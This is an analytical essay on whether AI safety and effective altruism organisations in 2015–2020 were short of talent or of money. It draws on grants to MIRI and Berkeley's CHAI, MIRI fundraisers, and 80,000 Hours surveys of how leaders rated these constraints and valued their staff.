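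Open Philanthropy's grant to the University of California, Berkeley, was closer to a clear case of people waiting for money. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Russell already had seven academic collaborators at three universities. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce the centre without substantial new funding, and knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, but the grant averaged $1.1 million a year.

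The centre's later growth also depended on recruitment, and Farquhar warned that slow hiring might hold back spending at new centres like this one. But the centre needed money before it could recruit. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to bring more researchers into the field, so in this case funding was a way to ease a shortage of people.

Doubts about MIRI's research limited Open Philanthropy's grants to it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000, because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach and found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives as a main reason a very positive review of one MIRI result by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had enough money for a larger grant in both years, but it lacked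 an expert opinion it trusted. The 2017 grant was meant to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, so MIRI still had to persuade other donors.

### MIRI's changing needs

MIRI's appeals to donors are the best record of how one AI safety organisation's needs changed. Four months before Todd's post, MIRI's executive director wrote in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that "our growth is limited by how much funding we have available" (Soares, 2015). MIRI had three researchers, and two more were about to start. Soares said $500,000 would let the team grow to ten within a year, and $6 million would pay for a second team working on a different approach. Donors gave $631,957 to the fundraiser.

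Both funding and the need to integrate new researchers limited MIRI's growth in 2016. MIRI (2017) reported that it had doubled its research team in 2015 and then deliberately slowed its growth in 2016 to integrate the newcomers. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser also fell about $160,000 short of a $750,000 target, and *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) described several potential researchers whom MIRI wanted to try out for three months, though it could not afford to try them all. Donors made up the shortfall by late December, but MIRI said that funding still limited the number of people it could try. Because it had already found these candidates, MIRI in 2016 resembled the poor organisation in the EA Forum's example more than the rich one.

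The position reversed in 2017. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI received several gifts from people who had grown rich as cryptocurrency prices rose. The larger Open Philanthropy grant also came that year, and MIRI's winter fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target. In its appeal that December, MIRI (2017) said it could expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires" and was generally willing to pay strong applicants whatever salary they needed. It even suggested that long-standing supporters might consider other projects that year, although it knew of none it thought a better use of the money. MIRI had good reason to stress its need for money in a fundraising appeal, so this admission deserves more weight than its earlier complaints of a shortage.

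MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff over two years. After almost a year, it had added two and had enough reserves to last about a year and a half (MIRI 2018). It had spent some of the unexpected money on recruitment, including higher salaries, a larger internship programme and eight free workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. The workshops had produced one full-time recruit and about ten good candidates. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff, and a ninth was due to start in February (MIRI 2019).

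More money did bring in more researchers, but slowly and at a high cost. MIRI spent about $5.3 million more in 2018 and 2019 than it would have at its 2017 level, or roughly $660,000 for each of the eight people it added. That figure includes the newcomers' pay, raises for existing staff and workshops that also supplied recruits to other organisations, so it is higher than the cost of recruiting one person. MIRI had also widened its search. In 2018 it wanted programmers good enough for a senior post at Google, and it did not require a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience. Some of the new staff may therefore have joined because of the looser requirements, not the extra money.

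In 2019, MIRI raised $601,120 towards a target of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed several possible reasons for the shortfall, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and MIRI's policy of keeping most research private, which left some donors unable to judge its work. It also suggested that some supporters had moved from earning to give to direct work as 80,000 Hours' advice developed. If so, the campaign to fill talent gaps had reduced donations to MIRI. MIRI still began 2020 with enough reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years and could pursue most of its plans, so missing the target did not leave it short of cash.

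### What a newcomer could get

New projects had much less money than Russell or MIRI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced grants of $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI, which together would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. In early 2017, Farquhar found that several very small strategy groups, including a team at Yale that studied the global politics of AI, were working mostly for low pay or none. These groups already had people doing the research, so at least part of the field needed money for salaries more than it needed researchers.

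Open Philanthropy paid for some training and junior posts, but often through established institutions. It gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a November 2019 grant to Berkeley of $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with Russell's centre. Newcomers could benefit from these grants only if the organisation that received the money gave them a place.

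Smaller donors could have supported newcomers directly, but they had trouble judging them. From 2016, the forum author Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organisations to help such donors choose. Larks weighed what each group had produced against the resources it had used, and admitted that the result was subjective. Later reviews also compared reserves with budgets to see which groups needed money soonest. One review singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, for producing a notable amount on about a tenth of the budget of larger groups, though this measured average rather than marginal output.

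*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* acknowledged that this method put new organisations at a disadvantage. Larks thought this was right because people who knew a new group well should fund it first, and other donors could follow once it had results they could check. The advice made sense for a donor who lived far from the field and had little time. But it made early funding depend on personal contacts, and a capable researcher without them had few options beyond an open competition like FLI's.

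## What organisation leaders reported in surveys and interviews

Surveys of EA leaders ran yearly from 2016 to 2020, and in every round with published ratings, respondents on average considered talent a tighter constraint than funding. Compared with spending totals, these surveys are more direct evidence of whether organisations needed people or money more.

The ratings describe EA organisations in general. From 2017 onwards, only about a fifth of respondents worked at research groups concerned with AI risk, and nobody published their ratings separately.

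### The ratings

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Scale | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | No figure | One scale, from 1 (talent) to 5 (funding) | 2.1 |
| August 2017 | 38 people | 86% | Two scales, each from 0 to 4 | Talent 2.5, funding 1.2 |
| June 2018 | 37 people | 67% | Two scales, each from 0 to 4 | Talent 2.8, funding 1.5 |
| Summer 2019 | 33 people | 59% | Two scales, each from 1 to 5 | Little change from 2018 |

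The 2016 scale ran from 1 (predominantly talent-constrained) to 5 (funding-constrained), with 3 as neutral. Peter McIntyre, who wrote up the results for 80,000 Hours, found that the average fell to 1.6 when he weighted the answers by organisation size, so the larger organisations reported being more talent-constrained.

Two 80,000 Hours reports give 2017 averages that differ by a tenth of a point, which is too little to affect the conclusion. Robert Wiblin's report gave 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding. A year later, Todd and Howie Lempel's report listed the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1. The difference may come from weighting, because Wiblin calculated size-weighted averages as well as ordinary ones, and Todd and Lempel dropped the weighting to save time.

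Aaron Gertler published the fourth round as *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* (2019). He charted the ratings and wrote that views of both constraints had "changed very little within the last year". The blogger agent18, in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, read the charts as about 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 for funding. Those readings are hard to reconcile with Gertler's comment. Gertler added a point to every 2018 score to match the new scale, which makes the 2018 averages 3.8 for talent and 2.5 for funding, so ratings of 3 and 1 would have been a large fall in both.

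No ratings appeared for 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the leaders' meeting with an online event that year, and the EA Forum page on the meetings lists survey reports only up to 2019. Todd's 2021 update for 80,000 Hours cited the 2020 respondents on the pace of giving, but not on what organisations lacked. Their median view was that donors should give away 3% of their capital a year.

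### One scale or two

A single scale records only which constraint is tighter. An organisation desperate for both staff and money would choose 3, and so would an organisation that had plenty of both. Suppose an organisation rates talent at t and funding at f on the later scales from 0 to 4. If its answer on the 2016 scale depended only on the difference, that answer would be roughly

s = 3 + (f − t)/2

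An organisation with t = 4 and f = 0 scores 1, and one with t = 0 and f = 4 scores 5. Equal ratings always score 3. The averages for 2017 and 2018 both convert to 2.35, not far from the 2016 figure of 2.1. The conversion is crude and the respondents changed, but there is little sign that the balance moved between 2016 and 2018.

Leaders rated talent and funding on separate scales, so they could say that neither constraint mattered much. Todd and Lempel remarked that many organisations in 2018 were "neither heavily constrained by funding or talent". They suggested that these organisations were already the right size or lacked something else, such as research insights or management capacity, but did not say how many organisations this described. A leader who rates talent at 1 and funding at 0 adds to the impression of a talent shortage in the averages, even though neither a recruit nor a donation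 would help that leader much.

The 2018 averages also understate how many leaders wanted money. The median rating for funding was 2 out of 4, up from 1 the year before, so at least half the respondents put it at the middle of the scale or higher. The talent and funding scales have no common unit, so average ratings of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding do not mean that a recruit was worth nearly twice as much as a donation of any particular size.

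The 2019 form defined the ends of each scale. A funding score of 1 meant that costs never limited the organisation in practice, and a 5 meant that it was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. A talent score of 5 meant that the organisation could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff. A 1 meant that it could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or capacity to absorb them. An organisation with excellent applicants and nobody to manage them should therefore have given talent a low score.

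The form also invited respondents to name other constraints. Eleven of the 17 published comments mention management, supervision, training or the difficulty of absorbing new staff. One respondent said that learning to do new kinds of work and training people for it held the organisation back "much more than the availability of good candidates". Some leaders therefore regarded these problems as separate from a shortage of talent, but the comments cannot establish how the two compared, because the form asked specifically for other constraints.

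### Doubling the money or doubling the applicants

In 2017, 80,000 Hours checked the ratings by measuring both constraints in the same unit. Eighteen respondents estimated how much more good their organisation would do over the next three years if its funding doubled rather than stayed constant, and then how much more it would do if its "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled instead.

Weighted by organisation size, leaders' average estimate was that they could do 28% more good with doubled funding and 49% more with doubled applicants. Without weighting, the averages were 36% and 48%, and the medians were 28% and 40%. The tenth percentile was 4% for funding and 22% for applicants, so some leaders expected almost nothing from extra money, while nearly all expected a fair amount from more applicants.

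The weighted figures, which Wiblin put in his summary, are weak evidence about AI safety. Answers were weighted by each organisation's share of the total budget, and Wiblin noted that GiveWell, which worked on global poverty, could account for 20% of a weighted average even if only one of its staff answered. The unweighted gap of 12 percentage points better reflects what a typical respondent thought.

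Even so, the question does not quite test Todd's definition, which compares a worker with a sum of money equal to the worker's salary. Doubling the funding of an organisation with a $2 million budget costs $2 million a year, but nobody estimated the cost of doubling its supply of good applicants. If a $200,000-a-year recruitment campaign would do it, applicants are far better value, but the organisation could get them by spending money. If doubling the supply would take $10 million a year, the extra funding does more good per dollar.

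The question was also ambiguous. A pool might double in quality-adjusted terms because twice as many people of the same standard applied, or because a few exceptional people did. Wiblin acknowledged that respondents may have interpreted the question quite differently. It is still more useful than the ratings, because leaders had to think about what more of each resource would achieve, and their answers still favoured talent.

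### How managers spent their time

One result from 2016 was some evidence against the claim. McIntyre asked what share of their time management teams spent on fundraising and on hiring. The averages were 12% for fundraising and 9% for hiring, and the median was 10% for both. Weighted by size, the averages were 10% and 9%. If talent was the tighter constraint, managers might have spent more time on hiring.

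McIntyre offered three possible explanations for this tension. Leaders might have believed that there were no suitable candidates to find, they might have been putting too little effort into hiring, or they might have spent much of their time keeping existing staff, which the question did not cover. A new organisation that was raising money to expand reported spending the most time on fundraising, which probably pulled up that average.

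Some organisations may also have felt secure about money because their managers spent a tenth of their time raising it. If so, they rated funding low partly because of work that could have gone into recruitment. Asked in 2017 about spending more to attract talent, two of the 16 leaders said they would move staff time from fundraising to hiring. A donation to either of those organisations would have directly eased its shortage of people.

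### Who answered

Most criticism of the surveys was about who was sampled. 80,000 Hours tried to include at least one person from every organisation with full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with effective altruism. This excluded many charities that people in the movement supported, including the Against Malaria Foundation.

Jacy Reese, who had answered the 2017 survey, objected to the mix of respondents in a comment on an EA Forum post by 80,000 Hours (2017). Among respondents with a known employer, Reese counted 14 in meta work, 12.5 in work on the far future, 3 in global poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare, with one organisation split between two causes. Reese argued that groups such as The Humane League, an animal charity, were as committed to effective altruism as MIRI or CSER. Reese also worried that Wiblin and 80,000 Hours favoured the causes with the most respondents.

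Wiblin replied that any definition would have borderline cases and that he had listed the organisations near the start of the report so readers could judge for themselves. Reese doubted that many readers would work out such qualifications. The argument mainly concerned which causes leaders ranked highest, but the same imbalance could have distorted the constraint ratings. Todd himself had argued in 2015 that animal advocacy groups were short of money.

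In one of two checks it ran in 2018, 80,000 Hours repeated its analysis with one vote per organisation, split among the organisation's respondents, and found no substantial change in its conclusions. It reported this check in its discussion of cause priorities and did not publish reweighted constraint ratings.

80,000 Hours also approached 20 people at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended, who had considered themselves effective altruists before taking their jobs. Thirteen replied. The main purpose was again to compare views on causes, but nine also rated their organisations' constraints on scales from 1 to 5. Talent averaged 3.6 and funding 2.6. Subtracting a point from each to match the main survey's scale gives 2.6 and 1.6, compared with 2.8 and 1.5 in that survey.

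This is a surprisingly good result for 80,000 Hours, because a shortage of money seemed most likely in the missing causes. But the median rating was 3 for both constraints, and nine people are too few to represent two large fields. The groups also disagreed about recruitment. Respondents to the main survey thought the movement's greatest difficulty was turning moderately involved people into dedicated ones, whereas staff at the animal and poverty groups gave more importance to attracting interest and encouraging first steps.

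Some of the surveyors also answered the surveys. Three people from 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the idea of talent gaps since 2015, responded in each of the years 2017, 2018 and 2019. Open Philanthropy, which had billions of dollars to give away, supplied five, four and six respondents in those years. About 35 people rated their constraints in 2018. Even if all seven from these two organisations had given talent a 4 and funding a 0, the other 28 would have averaged about 2.5 for talent and 1.9 for funding. In this extreme case, excluding the seven would halve the gap, but it would still favour talent.

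Few people answered for each organisation, and 80,000 Hours warned that many answers were gut reactions. Wiblin saw evidence of haste in 2017, when many respondents gave 1/x where they meant x on one of the trickier questions. Participation also varied by question, and in 2018 an average of 25 of the 37 people answered each one.

Todd and Lempel said that the similarity of the 2017 and 2018 results gave them more confidence in the earlier survey. The similarity should have added only a little confidence, because many of the same organisations took part both times and reading the previous year's results may have influenced respondents, as Todd and Lempel admitted when discussing the dollar values that leaders placed on staff.

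The 2019 sample was narrower. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the guests for their role in steering the whole movement, and Gertler agreed with critics that the event leaned towards longtermist causes. One critic estimated that about half the respondents worked in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The organisers did not invite Rethink Charity, which had supplied two respondents in 2018. Its co-founder Peter Hurford had publicly disagreed with the 2018 findings in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), saying that money and management capacity limited him more than a lack of good applicants did. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save said the same of money. His charity had taken part in 2016 but does not appear in the lists for 2017 or 2018. These omissions removed some of the leaders most likely to lower the average for talent, though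 they may have had nothing to do with the leaders' views.

Todd defended the 2019 sample in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*. Using a survey of about 2,500 people in the movement, he found that the leaders' priorities matched those of its most engaged half, which he estimated at 1,000 to 2,000 people. He compared views on which causes deserved resources, but he could not test the constraint ratings this way because most people in the movement do not run an organisation.

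A broader sample was still hard to get in 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research group, helped survey attendees of that year's successor to the leaders' meeting, and 25 answered. A shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven replies.

### AI safety in the surveys

The 2016 survey included AI Impacts as well as MIRI, FHI and CSER. Eight of the 38 respondents in 2017 came from these four groups and DeepMind. In 2018 the figure was eight of 37, with one person each from OpenAI and Russell's centre at Berkeley taking part for the first time. In 2019 it was seven of 33, including four from FHI.

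The sampling rule was a poor fit for AI safety. In 2017, Wiblin left out Russell's centre, one of the field's main academic groups, because he did not consider it an effective altruist organisation. He called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion" and explained that its respondent had recently left another surveyed organisation. The surveys therefore covered AI safety mostly through the views of people already close to the movement, often with one person's opinion representing a whole laboratory.

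The average could also hide large differences between these groups. MIRI took part in the August 2016 survey, when the typical organisation reported being somewhat shorter of talent than of money. MIRI's own answer is not public, but a few months later it told donors that it was "still fairly funding-constrained".

Someone who recruited for MIRI argued on the EA Forum that distinguishing between a shortage of talent and a shortage of money could mislead, because low pay can make the second look like the first. The recruiter said that MIRI had more trouble finding outstanding mathematicians who liked its approach than raising funds, but that with reliable funding it could hold seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, pay researchers to spend much of their time recruiting, and create posts for visiting professors. A leader with these views would probably rate talent above funding in a survey and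 still have a good use for a large donation.

The questions about skills are more directly relevant to AI. In 2017 and 2018, respondents could pick up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six for the movement as a whole. The table lists five of the most popular options and how many respondents chose each.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
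|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |

Machine learning and AI expertise rose from seventh to fourth place for respondents' own organisations, and from joint fourth to third for the movement as a whole. In 2019 it was fourth for organisations and sixth for the movement, according to a ranking that agent18 compiled. It was not one of the options in 2016, though two organisations mentioned mathematicians or AI researchers in their comments. In 2018, eleven respondents wanted AI expertise for their own organisation. Only eight respondents worked at the AI research groups, so at least three of the eleven worked elsewhere.

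In both years, more leaders thought the movement needed AI experts than wanted them for their own organisations. In 2018, 80,000 Hours told a Forum reader that the question about the whole movement referred to the best jobs in the world as a whole, not mostly to jobs at EA organisations. Many of the votes for AI expertise were therefore opinions about other employers, such as technology companies and universities, whose hiring the respondents may not have known well.

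Demand for AI expertise was fairly steady, but other rankings changed considerably from year to year, even though leaders were supposed to be looking five years ahead. Seven of the 16 organisations wanted web developers in 2016, but few respondents chose them a year later. Operations staff rose suddenly to first place in 2018. By Gertler's count, which adjusts for the different number of respondents, their combined total fell by 16 votes in 2019.

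A broad label such as AI expertise also might not describe what a particular group needed. At first, only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up MIRI's research. MIRI widened its search to engineers in 2018 because its researchers had found new lines of work to which engineers could contribute. In policy research, agent18 recounts, Carrick Flynn of FHI wrote in September 2017 that most work on AI policy had to wait until a few researchers had sorted out its vaguest questions, and that even extremely talented newcomers could contribute little directly before then.

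In the 2020 conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, Todd treated the surveys as one of several arguments, none of them decisive. AI safety was still his main example of a field that lacked people with a particular skill. He said that DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had money to hire more safety researchers, and that universities also had posts for them. He now thought the movement as a whole was short of specialists and of the capacity to find, assess, train and manage new people. He suggested dropping the term "talent constraint" because it was too general.

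## The dollar values placed on staff

80,000 Hours also asked leaders to price their staff in donations, because ratings from 0 to 4 cannot show how much money a recruit is worth. Typical answers ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee to millions for a senior one. According to 80,000 Hours, such figures were widely discussed and largely accepted by 2018. Nearly all of them are for EA organisations in general. Only one question, in 2018, was specifically about the value of AI safety researchers.

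### Three questions and their answers

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked each organisation how much it would need in donations "to be indifferent between hiring and not hiring" its most recent hire. The 2017 survey separated junior from senior staff. Leaders named the sum, paid today, that would have made up for a typical recent recruit "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years. The 2018 question was instead about the sum that would make up for an existing staff member "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years".

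| Survey | Employee | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Last hire | 12 | No figure | $307,000 | $505,000 | No figure | $77,000–307,000 |
| 2017 | Junior | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3M | $1M | $83,000 |
| 2017 | Senior | 24 | $500,000 | $1M | $8.2M | $19M | $333,000 |
| 2018 | Junior | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05M | $3.21M | $150,000 |
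| 2018 | Senior | 27 | $380,000 | $3M | $7.4M | $20M | $1M |

Typical junior posts in 2018 were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. Senior posts included directors of operations and research, chief executives and founders. Few applicants could expect to add as much as an organisation would lose if its founder left, so the dollar values for senior staff are a poor guide to the value of an experienced newcomer.

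The 2016 figure is a range because the question did not say whether the donation would arrive once or every year. 80,000 Hours first read the answers as one-off sums and concluded that people should earn to give if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would otherwise spend working at an organisation. In March 2017 it added a correction, which assumed that a person in their late twenties stays in a job for four years. The median answer was worth about $77,000 a year if leaders had meant a one-off sum, or $307,000 a year if they had meant an annual donation. In the annual case, someone earning to give would have had to donate about $2 million over four years to match the mean.

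For 2017 and 2018, the last column simply divides the median by three. That slightly understates the yearly value, because the money would arrive at once and the work would take three years. If S is the sum paid today, a the equivalent payment at the start of each year and r the annual discount rate, then

S = a × (1 + 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)²)

The median leader in 2018 discounted future donations at 16% a year. At that rate, the median value of a junior employee comes to about $173,000 a year, and that of a senior employee to about $1.15 million. In principle, these values are on top of salary, because an organisation that loses an employee also stops paying their salary.

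A few very large answers pull the means far above the medians. In its original report on the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours gave a mean of $7.6 million for senior staff, or $3.6 million without one outlier. With 24 answers, the difference implies that one respondent named roughly $100 million. 80,000 Hours concluded that this answer was not an error. Weighting by organisation size raised the mean to $12.8 million, and leaving out the same answer brought it down to $4.1 million. (The 2018 report, the source for the table, gave slightly higher means for 2017 than the original did.)

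High answers from several respondents, not just one, raised the 2018 mean. Nine of the 27 respondents said they would give up $10 million or more to keep a senior recruit, and their answers make up at least 45% of the total. The mean is better for estimating the combined value of many recruits, but only if the extreme answers are reliable. The median is a safer guide to a typical leader's view.

80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers as very similar to those from 2017. The means were similar, but the median for junior staff nearly doubled and the median for senior staff tripled. The new wording may explain part of the rise. In 2017 leaders imagined that a recruit had never been available, whereas in 2018 they imagined losing someone they had already paid to find and train. But the 2018 report's summary described the answers as the value of getting the right person three years earlier, which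 is closer to the 2017 question.

### The price of an AI safety researcher

The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a person to the community immediately. It described five people, three of whom could get jobs related to AI. Eighteen leaders answered, the fewest for any question.

| Person able to get a job in | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
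|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5M | $3.29M | $8.2M |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $190,000 | $1.43M | $3.95M | $10M |
| A senior US government security post related to AI | $450,000 | $2.5M | $11.83M | $21.5M |

80,000 Hours did not label the government row of its results, so this report matches that row to a job using the order of the jobs in the question. The other two medians were $950,000 for a researcher on catastrophic biological risks and $1 million for a China specialist about to start a master's degree. Technical researchers were valued more highly than strategy researchers by median but less highly by mean.

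These figures can't be compared with the values of existing staff. Leaders were pricing the arrival of someone who would not otherwise be in the community, which could mean a whole career rather than three years of work. The money also belonged to Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours warned that some respondents may have assumed the payment would displace that year's grants to effective altruist and long-term causes, while others may have thought of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", which might go to global health thirty years later. A leader who thought the displaced spending would do little good should have been willing to pay more for the same researcher.

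A whole career might seem worth ten times as much as three years, but leaders were in a great hurry. 80,000 Hours asked them to imagine swapping their last good recruit for two equally able people who would arrive X years later. The median respondent would wait only two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. Three respondents would wait only six months, a rate of 300%. If a researcher contributes the same amount every year, the share of the career's value that falls in the first three years is

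1 − 1/(1 + r)³

or 64% at a discount rate of 41%. The $2.5 million for a technical safety researcher then corresponds to about $1.6 million for three years, between the junior and senior medians for existing staff. At the 16% rate that leaders applied to donations, it corresponds to about $900,000. The 41% is probably too high, because some respondents saw little use for a second person with the same skills, which was not what 80,000 Hours had meant to ask.

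At most eight of the 18 respondents came from the AI safety groups listed in the survey, so most were pricing researchers for other employers. The answers are still the closest thing to a market price for AI safety talent in this period. They suggest that leaders thought a $1 million programme would be worthwhile if it produced one additional technical researcher who could get a job at a leading group. They do not show how much such a programme would have cost, or how many of its students would have reached that level.

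### Staff already found and trained

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* was 80,000 Hours' October 2018 reply to critics of slow hiring. It estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people over the previous year, more than readers might think. It attributed most of the remaining puzzle, why organisations that valued staff so highly did not hire faster, to the difference between a hire's value judged afterwards (ex post) and the value expected beforehand (ex ante).

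Ex post value is what an employee is worth once selection and training have succeeded. Ex ante value is what an organisation can expect before it begins to search. If p is the chance that a recruit works out, V their value if they do, L the loss if they don't, and c the cost of finding and training them, then

ex ante value = p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

If V is the 2018 junior median of $450,000, 60% of recruits work out, each failure costs $100,000 and each search costs another $100,000, the expected value of starting a search is $130,000, less than a third of the survey figure. Only the $450,000 comes from the survey, but 80,000 Hours said that even in well-run projects a substantial fraction of recruits leave fairly soon and cost more than they contribute. It added that one disgruntled employee can temporarily undo the work of several good recruits.

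Robert Wiblin, who wrote the question, defended the choice in the comments on the post. He argued that leaders can judge how they feel about a recruit now, but hindsight is likely to bias their memory of what they expected before making the offer. They would also struggle to forecast how well a future search would go. But Wiblin conceded that the framing had probably been a mistake, because the two values differ much more than most readers realised.

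### Valuable employees or low-value dollars

The size of the figures also depends on what an organisation would do with the money. Let V be the good an employee does over three years, after costs, and let m be the good the organisation would do with each extra dollar. The leader is indifferent when a donation of X dollars does as much good as the employee, so

X = V/m

A leader may put a high dollar value on an employee because the employee's work is very valuable or because extra money would achieve little for the organisation. Suppose an employee would produce 100 units of progress over three years. An organisation that gets one unit from each extra $1,000 should ask for $100,000 to give up that employee. A richer organisation that gets a tenth of a unit from each extra $1,000 should ask for $1 million for the same employee.

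In 2017, the median leader expected a 28% gain from three years of doubled funding. For an organisation with a budget of $2 million a year, that doubling would take an extra $6 million, so if the gain is proportional, $1 million would buy an improvement of just under 5%. An average member of a staff of 20 does 5% of the organisation's work. By this rough estimate, a leader could reasonably have valued even an average employee at $1 million, the 2017 median for senior staff. That figure far exceeds a salary mainly because leaders expected an extra dollar to do only about 28% as much good as the dollars they already had.

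The same calculation cannot explain the highest answers, because $10 million would correspond to nearly half of everything that organisation did. Leaders also rated funding as a tighter constraint in 2018 than in 2017, which should have reduced the sums they asked for, but the medians for staff went up. Because the wording changed, this is only weak evidence that plentiful funding was not the whole explanation.

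A leader could in principle pass unwanted money to a better use elsewhere, which would stop the value of extra money from falling too low. 80,000 Hours doubted that many respondents had considered this, since the question was about donations to their own organisation. It also pointed out that respondents would have answered differently if the money had come from their existing budgets. Someone might turn down a hypothetical gift of $1 million to keep a research assistant but refuse to cut $1 million from current spending for the same purpose.

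The distinction changes what an applicant should do. A suitable person should consider working at the organisation if V is high, but might do more good by earning to give to a poorer one if m is low.

### AGB's objections

In its October post, 80,000 Hours suggested that the figures were most relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a job offer or earn to give. A commenter called AGB, who had recruited staff for an organisation outside the movement, objected that such a person should use the ex ante value of a hire (its value before the hire is made), which nobody had published. When an organisation makes an offer, it has already paid to assess the candidate, but it still has to train them, spend time building trust and risk a poor fit. Earning to give involves none of this, so AGB argued that each new explanation of why hiring was so expensive strengthened the case for donating instead.

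Wiblin agreed that the numbers were not quite right for someone who already had a job offer. He guessed that the organisation has borne about half the cost of hiring by then, depending on whether there has been a trial period. But he argued that the cost of hiring also counts against donations, because the organisation must still find and train the new employees a donation pays for, so the two effects should cancel out.

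They cancel out only if the donations pay for additional staff. AGB thought the donations usually didn't, since organisations were limiting how fast they grew, according to the post itself. Extra money could instead go towards higher salaries, advertising or grants to other groups. AGB thought this was closer to how 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had used extra funding over the previous 18 months. Wiblin's reply therefore works for an organisation that has candidates but not the money to hire them, though such an organisation would not normally call itself talent-constrained.

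Todd argued that an organisation could hire slowly even if recruits were valuable to it. In his example, an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. A recruit who adds $1 million would raise its output by 10%, but senior managers may have even better uses for their time than hiring. The organisation then hires few people, although each one is still worth $1 million.

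AGB replied that the $1 million left out the managers' time. If every possible recruit decided overnight to earn to give, the world would lose less than $1 million per vacancy, because managers would be free to do something else. Hiring would make the world worse off if managers had something better to do. Managers who divided their time sensibly would keep hiring until one more recruit was worth about as much as the next best use of their time, so the net value of a marginal recruit would be close to zero.

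Todd accepted that costly hiring counts against taking such jobs, but he found AGB's method confusing. He argued that if every alternative counts as a cost, any action except the best has zero or negative value, so a ranked list would be clearer. AGB answered that the calculation had subtracted only one alternative, the managers' time, and still had to account for what the applicant gave up. Suppose a recruit would produce $1 million and the managers could otherwise have produced $950,000. Hiring the recruit then adds $50,000. But if the recruit would have donated $100,000 by earning to give, taking the job leaves the world $50,000 worse off.

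Todd expected leaders to have allowed at least partly for managers' time in their figures. AGB doubted it and said that leaders tended to lower their figures or add qualifications only when pressed. In a final reply, Todd said applicants should subtract the time spent hiring them, which the question had left out, but not the time later spent managing them, which a sensible answer would already include. He put hiring at one month of a senior employee's time and valued that month at five months of junior work, which would reduce the three-year value of a junior recruit by 5/36, or 14%. That would lower the 2018 junior median from $450,000 to about $388,000.

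AGB was right about the principle, and Todd conceded most of it. The size of the correction remained unknown because Todd's 14% leaves out the risk that a recruit fails, and no one asked respondents whether they had subtracted management time. If they had not, the correct value could be a small fraction of the reported one.

### What happens to the runner-up

AGB also raised an objection about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the job. In its early years, 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and saved most of the same people, the first surgeon's contribution is much smaller than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours later gave the idea less weight. According to its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), skilled jobs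 often stay empty when a candidate turns them down, because there is no suitable substitute.

Even when there is a substitute, that person can do something else if the first candidate takes the job. AGB set out the reasoning on 24 October 2018, in reply to Peter Hurford, who had said he would not give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a better recruit. Suppose the best candidate for a post would produce $500,000 of value a year and the runner-up $400,000. Writing V₁ and V₂ for those amounts and U for the value of whatever the runner-up does after being turned down, the gain to the world when the best candidate applies is

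V₁ − V₂ + U

The community gains $100,000 from hiring the better candidate if the runner-up does nothing useful, and the full $500,000 if the runner-up finds other work worth $400,000. The organisation gains only $100,000 in either case, so it should not pay more than that to attract the better candidate, even if the community as a whole should pay up to $500,000. Hurford and 80,000 Hours could therefore both be right.

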